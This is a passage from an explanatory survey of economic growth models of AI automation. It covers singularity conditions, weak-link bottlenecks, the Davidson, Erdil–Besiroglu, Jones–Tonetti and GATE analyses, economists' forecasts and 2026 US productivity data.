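A φ of 1 for the whole economy is very hard to defend. Even with λ at 0.5, a 23-fold increase in research would have raised the growth rate almost fivefold, but growth slowed. Spreading research over more products could absorb the increase, but φ would then have to be 1 within each product, and the evidence from chips and crops is against that. The patent data could still be consistent with φ = 1 if other forces have held growth back, but those forces would have had to offset a very large increase in research.

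φ therefore most plausibly lies between about −3 and 0.5, though values in the upper half of that range require substantial duplication of research or a large fall in researchers' ability. The evidence narrows down the ratio λ/(1 − φ) somewhat better. This ratio determines long-run growth in Jones's model and is probably between 0.25 and 1. With population growth of 1% a year, long-run growth would then be between 0.25% and 1% a year, well below the 2% of the past century and a half.

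## Models in which machines replace labour, 2017–2023

The low forecasts from Jones's model assume that people do the research. Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because an economy can save output and turn it into machines. Technology is accumulable too, but labour has not been since the demographic transition, when higher output stopped leading to more workers. If machines could do the work of labour, all of these inputs would grow with output, and Kremer's feedback from output to inventors would return, with more output leading to more machines instead of more births.

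### Replacing labour in the equations

Suppose that capital does some or all of the work in both production and research, and that the number of human workers is constant. Leaving out constants, the economy is

Y = A^σ K^α

dK/dt = sY

dA/dt = K^λ A^φ

σ measures how strongly technology raises output, and s and φ mean the same as before. As in Zeira's model of automation, α is the share of production tasks that machines do. λ is now the exponent on capital in research. If research involves no duplication, λ equals the share of research tasks that machines do.

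Dividing the second equation by the third removes time:

dK/dA = s A^(σ−φ) K^(α−λ)

Collecting K on one side and A on the other, then integrating, shows that once both are large

K^(1−α+λ) is proportional to A^(1−φ+σ)

Capital therefore becomes a power of technology. Putting this back into the research equation gives dA/dt = k A^r again, with

r = 1 + [λσ − (1−φ)(1−α)] / (1 − α + λ)

When φ is below 1, r is above 1, and technology reaches infinity in finite time, if

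λσ > (1−φ)(1−α)

The left side measures how strongly capital feeds into ideas and ideas feed into output. The right side combines the diminishing returns to ideas with the diminishing returns to capital. If machines do everything in production, α is 1 and the right side is zero, so the inequality holds for every φ below 1. Ideas becoming harder to find can then delay the singularity but not prevent it. When σ is 1, the inequality is also Kremer's condition for an infinite population.

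Aghion, Jones and Jones published the condition with a faulty proof, and Philip Trammell noticed and corrected the error. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026), Charles Jones recounts giving the problem to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025. It produced a short proof that he wished he had found himself in 2017. The condition did not change, and machines' wear and tear does not affect it.

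The table shows how much depends on the last few tasks. It sets σ at 1 and φ at −2, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy, and assumes machines do the same share of tasks in production and research. Then r is 4 times that share, minus 2. Every economy starts with output growing at 3% a year.

| Share of tasks done by machines | r | Growth in year 100 | Growth in year 150 | Singularity |
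|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | −0.7 | 1.0% | 0.7% | none |
| 70% | 0.8 | 2.6% | 2.4% | none |
| 75% | 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% | none |
| 80% | 1.2 | 3.5% | 3.8% | year 700 |
| 100% | 2 | 7.5% | 30% | year 167 |

The dates are not forecasts, because they assume that growth starts at 3%. Full automation could immediately raise growth well above that rate if machines that replace workers were cheap to build.

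Automating research alone has a weaker effect. If machines do all the research but capital's exponent in production stays at one third, the condition becomes φ > −0.5, and the previous section's estimates include values above and below −0.5. If machines do all the production and none of the research, the result is the Type I explosion described earlier, with no singularity. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their survey that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

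A fixed input such as land brings back some diminishing returns. Suppose machines do all the work and land's share of income is 5%, so that α is 0.95. With φ at −2, the right side of the condition is 3 × 0.05, or 0.15, which is well below the 1 on the left, so the singularity still occurs. Land's share would have to reach one third to prevent it. But this production function assumes that more machines can always make up for scarce land. If each unit of output needed some minimum amount of land or energy, output could not rise past a ceiling, however fast it had grown before.

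### Weak links

In 2017, Aghion and colleagues gave four examples of growth explosions. The first is the Type I case. In the second, machines do all the research but people still make the goods, and output becomes infinite if φ is positive. The third is the Cobb-Douglas economy in the table, where automating enough tasks causes an explosion. In the fourth, an AI improves itself according to dA/dt = A^(1+φ), so its intelligence becomes infinite if φ is positive. Output also becomes infinite only if the AI can find ways to raise productivity in physical work.

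The third example works because Cobb-Douglas lets additional machines make up for the tasks that only people can do. Elsewhere in the paper they use a production function in which this is much harder. It combines a continuous range of tasks, where X_i is the amount done of task i:

Y = A (∫ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

with ρ below zero. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), is then below 1, so production cannot do without any task, and the tasks that improve most slowly limit the total. These are weak links. Take ρ at −1 and let machines do half the tasks in unlimited quantities, while people do the rest as before. Output doubles and then stops rising. Under this function an explosion requires machines to do every task, whereas the Cobb-Douglas economy in the table needed a little over 75%.

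The economist William Baumol described the same mechanism in 1967. When productivity grows quickly in some industries, their prices fall and a larger share of spending goes to industries that improve slowly. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The share of tasks that machines do approaches 100%, yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two thirds of all income.

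Weak links in research have a similar effect. As machines take over research tasks, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on the tasks that remain, which works like an increase in their number. If ρ is −1 and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the effect is the same as 2% annual growth in the number of researchers. In Jones's formula, with a φ of −1 and a constant population, this gives steady growth of 1% a year, where the original model would give none. Continuing automation could therefore explain why growth continues, without implying that it will speed up.

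Even complete automation might not produce explosive growth. The best ideas may be hard to find for any researcher, human or not, and Aghion and colleagues note that AI "would not change what is in the pond". Physical laws also limit some essential tasks. Computers became about 10^11 times faster between the Second World War and 2016, but power plants, which face thermodynamic limits, improved only modestly. The gains in computing did not speed up economic growth. Aghion and colleagues also describe a problem with incentives. If people must complete the second stage of each invention and machines make the first stage almost instant, the next invention arrives before anyone can profit from the last. Nobody would then pay for the human part of research, and growth would taper off.

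The weak-link argument is strongest when AI can do most tasks but not all. It is weaker when AI can do every task, because AI could then also work on the tasks that are slow to improve. The argument also does not establish how large the one-off gain from partial automation would be, which became the main point of dispute a few years later.

### Looking for signs of a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked in ordinary economic statistics for the signs that should appear if machines were already replacing labour on the way to explosive growth. His answer depended on how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

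The most obvious sign of an explosion in growth would be rising productivity growth, but Herrendorf and colleagues' figures show a slowdown in the United States. Capital's share of income should also rise as machines take over more tasks. It has risen in the United States, though that can have other causes. A third sign would be capital growing faster than output. The British figures show this, but growth there had nearly stopped, so it was hardly evidence of an explosion.

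If output is held back by the tasks machines can't yet do, these indicators could give little warning of an explosion. Capital's share of income can stay near one third while machines take over almost every task, as in Aghion and colleagues' simulation, and most of the gain in output comes when the last tasks are automated. The data are therefore good evidence that no explosion had begun, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could do all the remaining work.

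### Davidson's report and its reviewers

Tom Davidson wrote *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a probability of about 80% that AI would transform the economy by 2100. Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave a good reason to dismiss such an estimate. He defined explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate.

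Three arguments persuaded him that this was possible. First, the historical feedback loop, in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas, could return with AI systems in place of people. Second, many models designed to explain steady modern growth also predict explosive growth once capital can substitute well for labour. Third, 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to rule out another acceleration, even for someone who distrusts all the models. He also assigned a probability of about 75% to the view that population growth ultimately explains modern growth, which implies a slowdown this century without advanced AI. He concluded that explosive growth and stagnation were both plausible.

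All the economists who answered a survey about growth up to 2100 thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. Davidson gave this limited weight because the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention AI.

Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors, reviewed Davidson's report in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* and called 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth had risen tenfold once, from 0.3% to 3%, and might do so again. Jones replied that the ratio depends on a guess about ancient growth. If the early rate was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, but on any estimate growth increased by only about 3 percentage points. Davidson accepted that this weakened his argument, but added that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%.

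Jones also pointed out that 30% annual growth would make income about 700 times higher after 25 years. Such an economy would have to replace its equipment and infrastructure every few years, while the owners of the old equipment and the workers trained to use it lobbied against the change. Experiments might slow research, since an AI that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for it to be built.

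Jones's main objection was that bottlenecks would limit growth. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of American GDP to a few per cent. More self-driving cars would not shorten a journey, and could lengthen it by adding to traffic. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%.

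Davidson replied that output would quadruple with a standard elasticity of two thirds. In the weak-link function, if workers stay in their current tasks, that elasticity does quadruple output, and a gain of 50% requires an elasticity of about 0.37. But if the workers whom AI replaces move into the other half of the tasks, output at least doubles at any elasticity, because those tasks then have twice as many workers. Jones's 50% is therefore too low for an economy that has had time to adjust, though it could be right for the first few years.

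Davidson also suggested that AI could raise everyone to the living standard of people who now spend $1 million a year. This would require little new infrastructure and raise world income per person a hundredfold, which takes about 18 years at 30% growth. Jones objected that this was a theory of catching up rather than growth at the frontier. Poor countries already fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would solve those problems. By the end of the exchange, Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than sustained growth at that rate.

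In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Anton Korinek worried that an economy of AI systems could expand rapidly while human GDP stagnated, since GDP measures what people consume and invest in. He imagined people on one island selling oil to AIs on another, where technology improves every year. The people receive remarkable services in return, but these make up a small part of what they buy, and the AIs' demand drives up the price of energy. Korinek considered this one of the central scenarios, and thought human living standards might even fall.

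Measured growth can lag behind technology even without a separate AI economy. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, explains that GDP growth is an average of the growth in output of individual goods, weighted by their shares of spending. If half of spending goes on goods whose output grows at 50% a year and half on goods growing at 2%, GDP grows at 26%. If the fast-growing goods' share of spending then falls to a tenth, GDP growth falls to about 7%, although output of each good is growing as fast as before.

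Korinek was also wary of extrapolation. Living things stayed tiny for billions of years and then grew larger at an increasing pace up to the dinosaurs, but the trend did not continue indefinitely. He thought growth models were most useful for identifying the condition to watch, which is whether the accumulable inputs have increasing returns. He saw no clear sign in the data that labour had gradually become easier to replace.

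### Erdil and Besiroglu's counterarguments

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, used the same 30% threshold and tried to quantify the objections. Both worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Their first argument for explosive growth is the derivation above. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimates, they found that output explodes if the exponents on accumulable inputs in production add up to more than 0.68. With constant returns and no fixed inputs, the sum would be 1, well above 0.68.

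That margin also answers a criticism in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, which traces both this projection and Davidson's to the AK model. Solow complained that steady growth in an AK economy needs an exponent of exactly 1, but explosive growth in this model needs only an exponent above 0.68. His other complaint still applies, because the equations end in infinite output and must fail before then.

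In their second argument, growth does not require new ideas. If firms can build digital workers, the workforce grows with investment, and growth depends on what each digital worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that software could match its efficiency. At 2023 hardware prices, they estimated a cost of $15,000 per worker. With a saving rate of 20%, this gives growth of 30% a year.

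The $15,000 figure looks too low. By the paper's own hardware numbers, it pays for roughly one year of such a worker's computing. Buying the hardware outright, with three years of electricity, costs about $37,500, which would lower growth from 30% to about 16%. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as the paper assumes, growth falls to 6% even at the original price. The calculation also leaves out robots and treats wear and tear as negligible. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, so an error of this size only delays the result by a few years.

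The remaining argument is that partial automation is enough for a burst of growth, even with weak links. If AI makes most tasks practically free and everyone moves into the rest, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where f is the share of tasks left to people. The table gives Erdil and Besiroglu's results for two elasticities, along with the average growth rate if the whole gain takes 40 years.

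| Tasks left to people | Output multiplied by, elasticity 0.71 | Growth over 40 years | Output multiplied by, elasticity 0.33 | Growth over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,000 | 30% | 89 | 12% |
| 10% | 3,200 | 22% | 32 | 9% |
| 25% | 128 | 13% | 8 | 5% |

Only the most favourable case averages 30% growth a year. The least favourable is slower than China's catch-up growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at about 10% a year. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as its extent. An eightfold rise gives 30% annual growth only if it takes less than eight years. The factors also assume unlimited AI work on the automated tasks, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

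They then judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth. They used "unlikely" for a probability of 10–33% and "very unlikely" for 1–10%.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The incentives to use it are enormous, and training gets cheaper | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could rise about 1,000-fold | Unlikely |
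| Automation takes many decades | The last tasks bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to work unsupervised | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks | Unlikely |
| Statistics fail to record the growth | Past GDP estimates show little systematic bias | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Cheap digital workers raise growth without new ideas | Very unlikely |
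| People prefer goods and services from other people | Such tasks are probably only 5–10% of the total | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physical laws limit output | The economy is still very far from those limits | Very unlikely |

They base their discussion of regulation on a comparison with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have slowed but not stopped. They also cite Britain's attempt from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers at home, which smugglers largely defeated. But Britain was trying to stop other countries from using machines they wanted. If governments restricted AI because their own voters or workers feared it, their position would be closer to the one Benjamin Jones described.

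They started from a 40% chance that some fixed input would become a new bottleneck before growth rose tenfold, based on how rarely this seems to have happened in the past, and lowered it after looking at particular inputs. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand 67-fold. At 30% growth, an economy that never learned to use land more efficiently would fill that space in 16 years. There is therefore enough land for an episode of explosive growth, but a long one would depend on continued technical progress.

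They found slow automation a more compelling objection than most. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. But they thought even 40 years was near the upper limit for the time between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation, because computing power and software were improving so quickly. Robotics is the most plausible exception, since it may need far more data and research than automating office work does.

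Erdil and Besiroglu rate explosive growth this century as "about as likely as not", or 33–66%, if AI can do most or all human work. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, puts the chance at perhaps slightly better than even. These odds are higher than the ratings of the individual objections would suggest if the objections were independent. If the five "unlikely" objections each had a 20% chance of being decisive and the other four had 5%, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be only 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent, because several fail together if tasks substitute for one another fairly easily, or if large numbers of very capable AI systems can find ways around bottlenecks.

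## Bottlenecks and economists' forecasts of growth from AI, since 2023

Since 2023, economists who doubt explosive growth have increasingly argued that weak links would prevent it, and they now rely on this objection more than any other. One of them is Charles Jones, who in 2017 helped work out the conditions for a growth explosion.

### How one slow task limits output

Write ε for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The weak-link production function from the previous section, with a finite number of tasks, is

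Y = (a_1 X_1^ρ + a_2 X_2^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

X_i is the amount of task i and a_i its importance. When ε is below 1, ρ is negative, so X_i^ρ shrinks towards zero as X_i grows. An infinite amount of one task therefore removes its term from the sum, but the other terms remain and output stays finite. In competitive markets, each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of costs. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

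(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1−ε))

Suppose one task takes a tenth of all costs and nobody can improve it, while machines become infinitely productive at everything else. Then 1/(1 − s) is 10. If ε is 0.5, output rises tenfold and stops there. If ε is 0.3, it rises only 2.7-fold.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of US GDP, and to cognitive work, which they put at a third. The table shows the factor by which output rises in these two cases and in the example above.

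| Elasticity, ε | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work | Unlimited everything except one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 1,000 |

If ε were 1, every entry would be infinite, so the effect of partial automation depends heavily on a number that economists know only roughly. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite a 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young of 0.4 to 0.5, but that is the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole. In Jones and Tonetti's model, this differs from the elasticity between tasks once firms can automate.

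The formula also assumes that workers never change tasks. If people did all the work in the example before automation and then moved into the one remaining task, that task would have ten times as many workers, and output would rise 27-fold instead of 2.7-fold at an ε of 0.3. If cognitive work were automated and the displaced workers did physical jobs as well as the people already in them, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Displaced workers may be less productive in physical jobs, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

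Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses computers to illustrate weak links. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones also suggests that keeping growth from falling below 2% may take inventions as important as electricity and the internet. In the published version of the essay, which counts cognitive labour as half of all inputs, replacing all of that labour raises GDP by 19%, according to the blog Conversable Economist, whose author edits the journal that published it. That result corresponds to an ε of 0.2.

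Jones thinks growth may well accelerate if machines can do everything people do, but that most of the gain will come only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

### Jones and Tonetti's projection

To estimate how long that would take, Jones and Tonetti first measured past automation. In their model, either a machine or a person can do each task, and firms switch to the machine once it becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of switching, so the gain from automation comes only afterwards, because machines improve faster than people.

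They needed to know which tasks firms had automated and when, but nobody collects that data. They therefore had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list each industry's essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one by a given date. The list included only tasks that existed throughout the period and that people could in principle do. Across American private business, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

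Combining this with official productivity data, Jones and Tonetti found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, at least 87% of the TFP growth since then would not have happened. This is the best historical evidence for weak links, but it depends on ChatGPT's answers. If the true automation rate were half as high, the estimated gap in improvement rates would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

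To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an equation for ideas with λ = 1 and φ = −2, the values closest to Bloom and colleagues' estimates. Research uses goods instead of researchers, so automating production also automates research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one version of the model, machines across the economy improve as fast relative to people as they have in private business since 1950. In the other, they improve as fast relative to people as they have in the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

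| | Historical rate | Computer-industry rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | about 2.2% | almost 10% |
| Income in 2040 relative to constant 2% growth | 3% higher | 2.4 times as high |
| Infinite income, if machines eventually do every task | after 2100 | before 2060 |

At the historical rate, income in 2060 is only 13% above what constant growth would give. The paper is a draft, and these figures have changed a little. Jones's slides showed gains of 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060 in February 2026, and 4% and 15% in May. Projected growth in 2040 in the fast version changed more, rising from almost 10% in March to 13% in May.

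The long-run results depend on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, growth explodes in both versions. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In between is a case in which the share left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth then explodes if the following ratio is above 1:

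(h + x/(1 − ε)) / G

Here h is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, x is the yearly automation rate and G is the initial growth rate of total output. With h at 0.5%, x at 1.7%, ε at 0.3 and G at 3%, the ratio is about 0.98 (their exact calculation gives 0.95). For the computer industry, where x is about 4%, the ratio is about 2.

So even the cautious version of the model is very close to an explosion. At a ratio of 0.95, growth rises over a very long time towards 19% a year without exploding. An automation rate of 1.8% instead of 1.7% would push the ratio above 1, and half the measured rate would lower long-run growth to about 1.3%. Nobody can measure automation that accurately, so the model gives almost no information about whether growth eventually explodes. The slow start depends much less on the exact automation rate. In the historical version, the three cases are indistinguishable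 for the next 75 years, and even at the computer industry's pace the explosion takes about 40 years.

### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

The near-term projection therefore depends on whether AI will automate tasks at the same pace as in the past. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. Nothing in the model is specific to AI, and a growth economist ten years ago would have recognised all its parts.

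Coey lists several things the model leaves out. Ideas in the model improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is holding production back. The model also treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. The values of λ and φ come from research done by people, and AI might raise both by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Finally, the model has no separate stock of digital workers, which could grow with investment and directly relieve the labour shortage.

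Some of these objections are stronger than others. Firms have always had a reason to work on their bottlenecks, so the historical automation rate already reflects that effort. The model also lets machines replace people completely at any task they can do, so digital workers would change the result only by making machines good at many tasks at once. The real disagreement is whether they would. Jones and Tonetti's data describe machines that engineers designed for one job at a time, and a general-purpose system might not follow the same pattern. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

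Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity matters so much only because people do the slow tasks. The blogger expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. After that, the blogger argues, the remaining bottlenecks will be things like energy, and growth should reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti instead expect people to go on caring for confused elderly patients, rewiring old buildings and teaching kindergarten for several decades. The blogger's argument is sound if the robots arrive, but the evidence for 2030 is mostly AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests, and progress on physical work may not follow.

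Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, used Epoch AI's simulation model, GATE, to test how much bottlenecks slow growth. GATE has weak links too, but its default ρ is −0.65, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. In the model, world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year once it can do somewhere between 50% and 70%.

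The GATE paper calls its own model's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. It therefore adds three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so invest less, investors do not know how much work AI will ever be able to do, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around the point of full automation.

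Much of the difference between GATE's 20% growth at 30% automation and Jones and Tonetti's slower growth is in timing, because AI moves through the tasks in years in GATE instead of decades. At GATE's elasticity, unlimited AI work on 30% of tasks raises output about 2.5-fold if the displaced workers move to the other 70%. That is only about five years of growth at 20%, so the boom would end unless AI kept taking over more tasks. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, the same automation raises output about 1.7-fold. In both models, partial automation gives a limited gain and full automation gives explosive growth.

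GATE also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when the largest announced project was worth $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but they admit that investors may know about obstacles the model omits. Investment pays for the AI workers who drive growth in GATE, so an error in its investment figures would carry over to its growth rates. Potlogea and Ho conclude that it is unreasonable to be nearly certain either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

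### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast does not depend on weak links at all. Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, used the rule that a small improvement in some tasks raises productivity by those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the saving in cost. About 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, and he assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. That makes 4.6% of all tasks. The average saving in cost was about 14%, so

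0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or a rise of about 0.7% in TFP over ten years, which is 0.07 percentage points a year.

All three inputs come from early evidence. The exposure figure is based on what GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision. The savings come from experiments in which people wrote documents or answered customers with a chatbot's help. AI systems now complete whole pieces of work on their own, and by May 2026 Jones was citing a model that had outperformed every human candidate on Anthropic's two-hour coding exam. Acemoglu also left out any effect on science because he thought it unlikely to be large within ten years. AI already automates parts of research, so that assumption is also out of date.

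The formula still works, but its result depends entirely on its inputs. If AI cut costs by half in 40% of tasks, TFP would rise by 20% over ten years, or nearly 2 points a year. Even without assuming such a large change, other economists who chose higher inputs got higher results. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, and that a study by Francesco Filippucci and co-authors estimated 0.25 to 0.6.

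All these gains are one-off increases in the level of productivity. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare them to the gains from the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. They regard AI's effect on innovation as the crucial open question, because a technology that makes research itself more productive can raise growth for much longer. Acemoglu's calculation cannot answer that question, and official statistics cannot yet do so either. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, the literature on AI and growth rests mainly on models because large-scale use began so recently.

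### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues asked about AI directly, unlike the survey of economists that Davidson had discounted. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters (forecasters with excellent records) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

Respondents forecast US growth overall and then under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows median forecasts of yearly GDP growth over the five years up to the date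 given.

| | Overall, 2050 | Rapid scenario, 2030 | Rapid scenario, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The median economist expects machines that outperform people at most work to add one percentage point to growth. The typical economist's 80% range for 2050 in the rapid scenario runs from 1% to 7%, far below Davidson's threshold of 30%. The AI experts' median is 5.3%. The economists' forecasts are low partly because they expect labour force participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050 in the rapid scenario, which alone takes about half a percentage point a year off growth. In that scenario, they expect TFP to grow by 2.5% a year by 2050, compared with 1.5% in their overall forecast.

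Weak links alone cannot justify such a small increase. Even at an ε of 0.3, unlimited machine work on 95% of tasks would raise output 3.6-fold without any worker changing jobs. Spread over 25 years, that would add about 5 percentage points a year to growth. Machines that only matched the cost of human labour would add much less at first, because switching to them would save nothing, but they would presumably keep getting cheaper. The economists' forecasts make sense only if firms are slow to adopt AI, or if something other than labour runs short.

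In their written explanations, the economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, the time it takes to build data centres, an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change. Some thought that mass unemployment or social unrest could reduce output. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, adds that several economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed country had ever sustained it. Several of these reasons had come up in a 2023 debate in the magazine *Asterisk* between Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, an innovation economist who took the sceptical side.

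The comparison with electricity is reasonable for technologies that firms had to rebuild their factories around. It is weaker for AI that can plan the reorganisation, write the software and train the staff itself, which the rapid scenario appears to include. Davidson's example of an economist in 1600 also applies to the argument from precedent. Shortages of energy and chips are a stronger reason to expect slower growth, because more intelligence does not remove them quickly.

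The survey's organisers contacted almost 4,900 experts to get this sample, and the economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those invited, though reweighting the answers made little difference. The scenario probabilities date from before March 2026, but the growth forecasts for the rapid scenario should age better because they do not depend on how likely that scenario is. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how capable AI would become. Better AI will therefore not settle the disagreement until its effects show up in economic data.

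### What the productivity figures show

US output per hour in nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The Bureau's first estimate for that quarter was 3.6%, so a single quarter means little. Over the previous year productivity rose by 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% since 1947.

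US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Forecasts collected by Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, put growth in the next quarter at 2.9%. The first estimate of third-quarter growth was 3.4%, which Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, credited to AI investment and consumer spending. Spending on data centres counts as output as soon as companies build them, even if the AI they run never makes anyone more productive, so strong GDP growth during an investment boom doesn't support either side of the debate over growth from AI.

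The forecasts imply very different figures for these years:

| Forecast | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP growth 0.07 points higher |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP growth 0.5 to 1.3 points higher |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical rate | growth in income per person rising from 2.0% to about 2.2% by 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry rate | growth in income per person above 4% now and above 6% by 2030 |
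| GATE without added obstacles | world output growing by 23% in 2027 |

Productivity growth of 2.4% is so far much too low to fit the last two forecasts, but it can't show which of the first three is most accurate. The effects predicted by Acemoglu and by the historical version of Jones and Tonetti's model are smaller than the Bureau's revision to a single quarter. The improvement since 2019 is about the size that Aghion and Bunel expect, but that period includes the pandemic and begins three years before ChatGPT's release.

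Workers' share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is one of the signs Nordhaus looked for, but it is ambiguous. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year, so there is no sign yet of the general-purpose robots that the fastest forecasts depend on. If growth in income per person is still near 2% in 2030, that will rule out the computer-industry version of Jones and Tonetti's model. A later explosion would still be possible, because in the historical version growth looks almost the same until about 2100 whether or not it eventually explodes.

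## Diminishing returns in AI research

AI research may be the first field in which machines do most of the research, because much of the work happens on computers and needs few robots. Since about 2024, researchers have been applying Jones's idea production function to AI research to find out whether better AI would speed it up enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

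### Replacing researchers with software

In Jones's equation, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ, let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work an AI does with a given amount of computing power. If AIs do all the research, the amount of research labour is computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency:

L = CA

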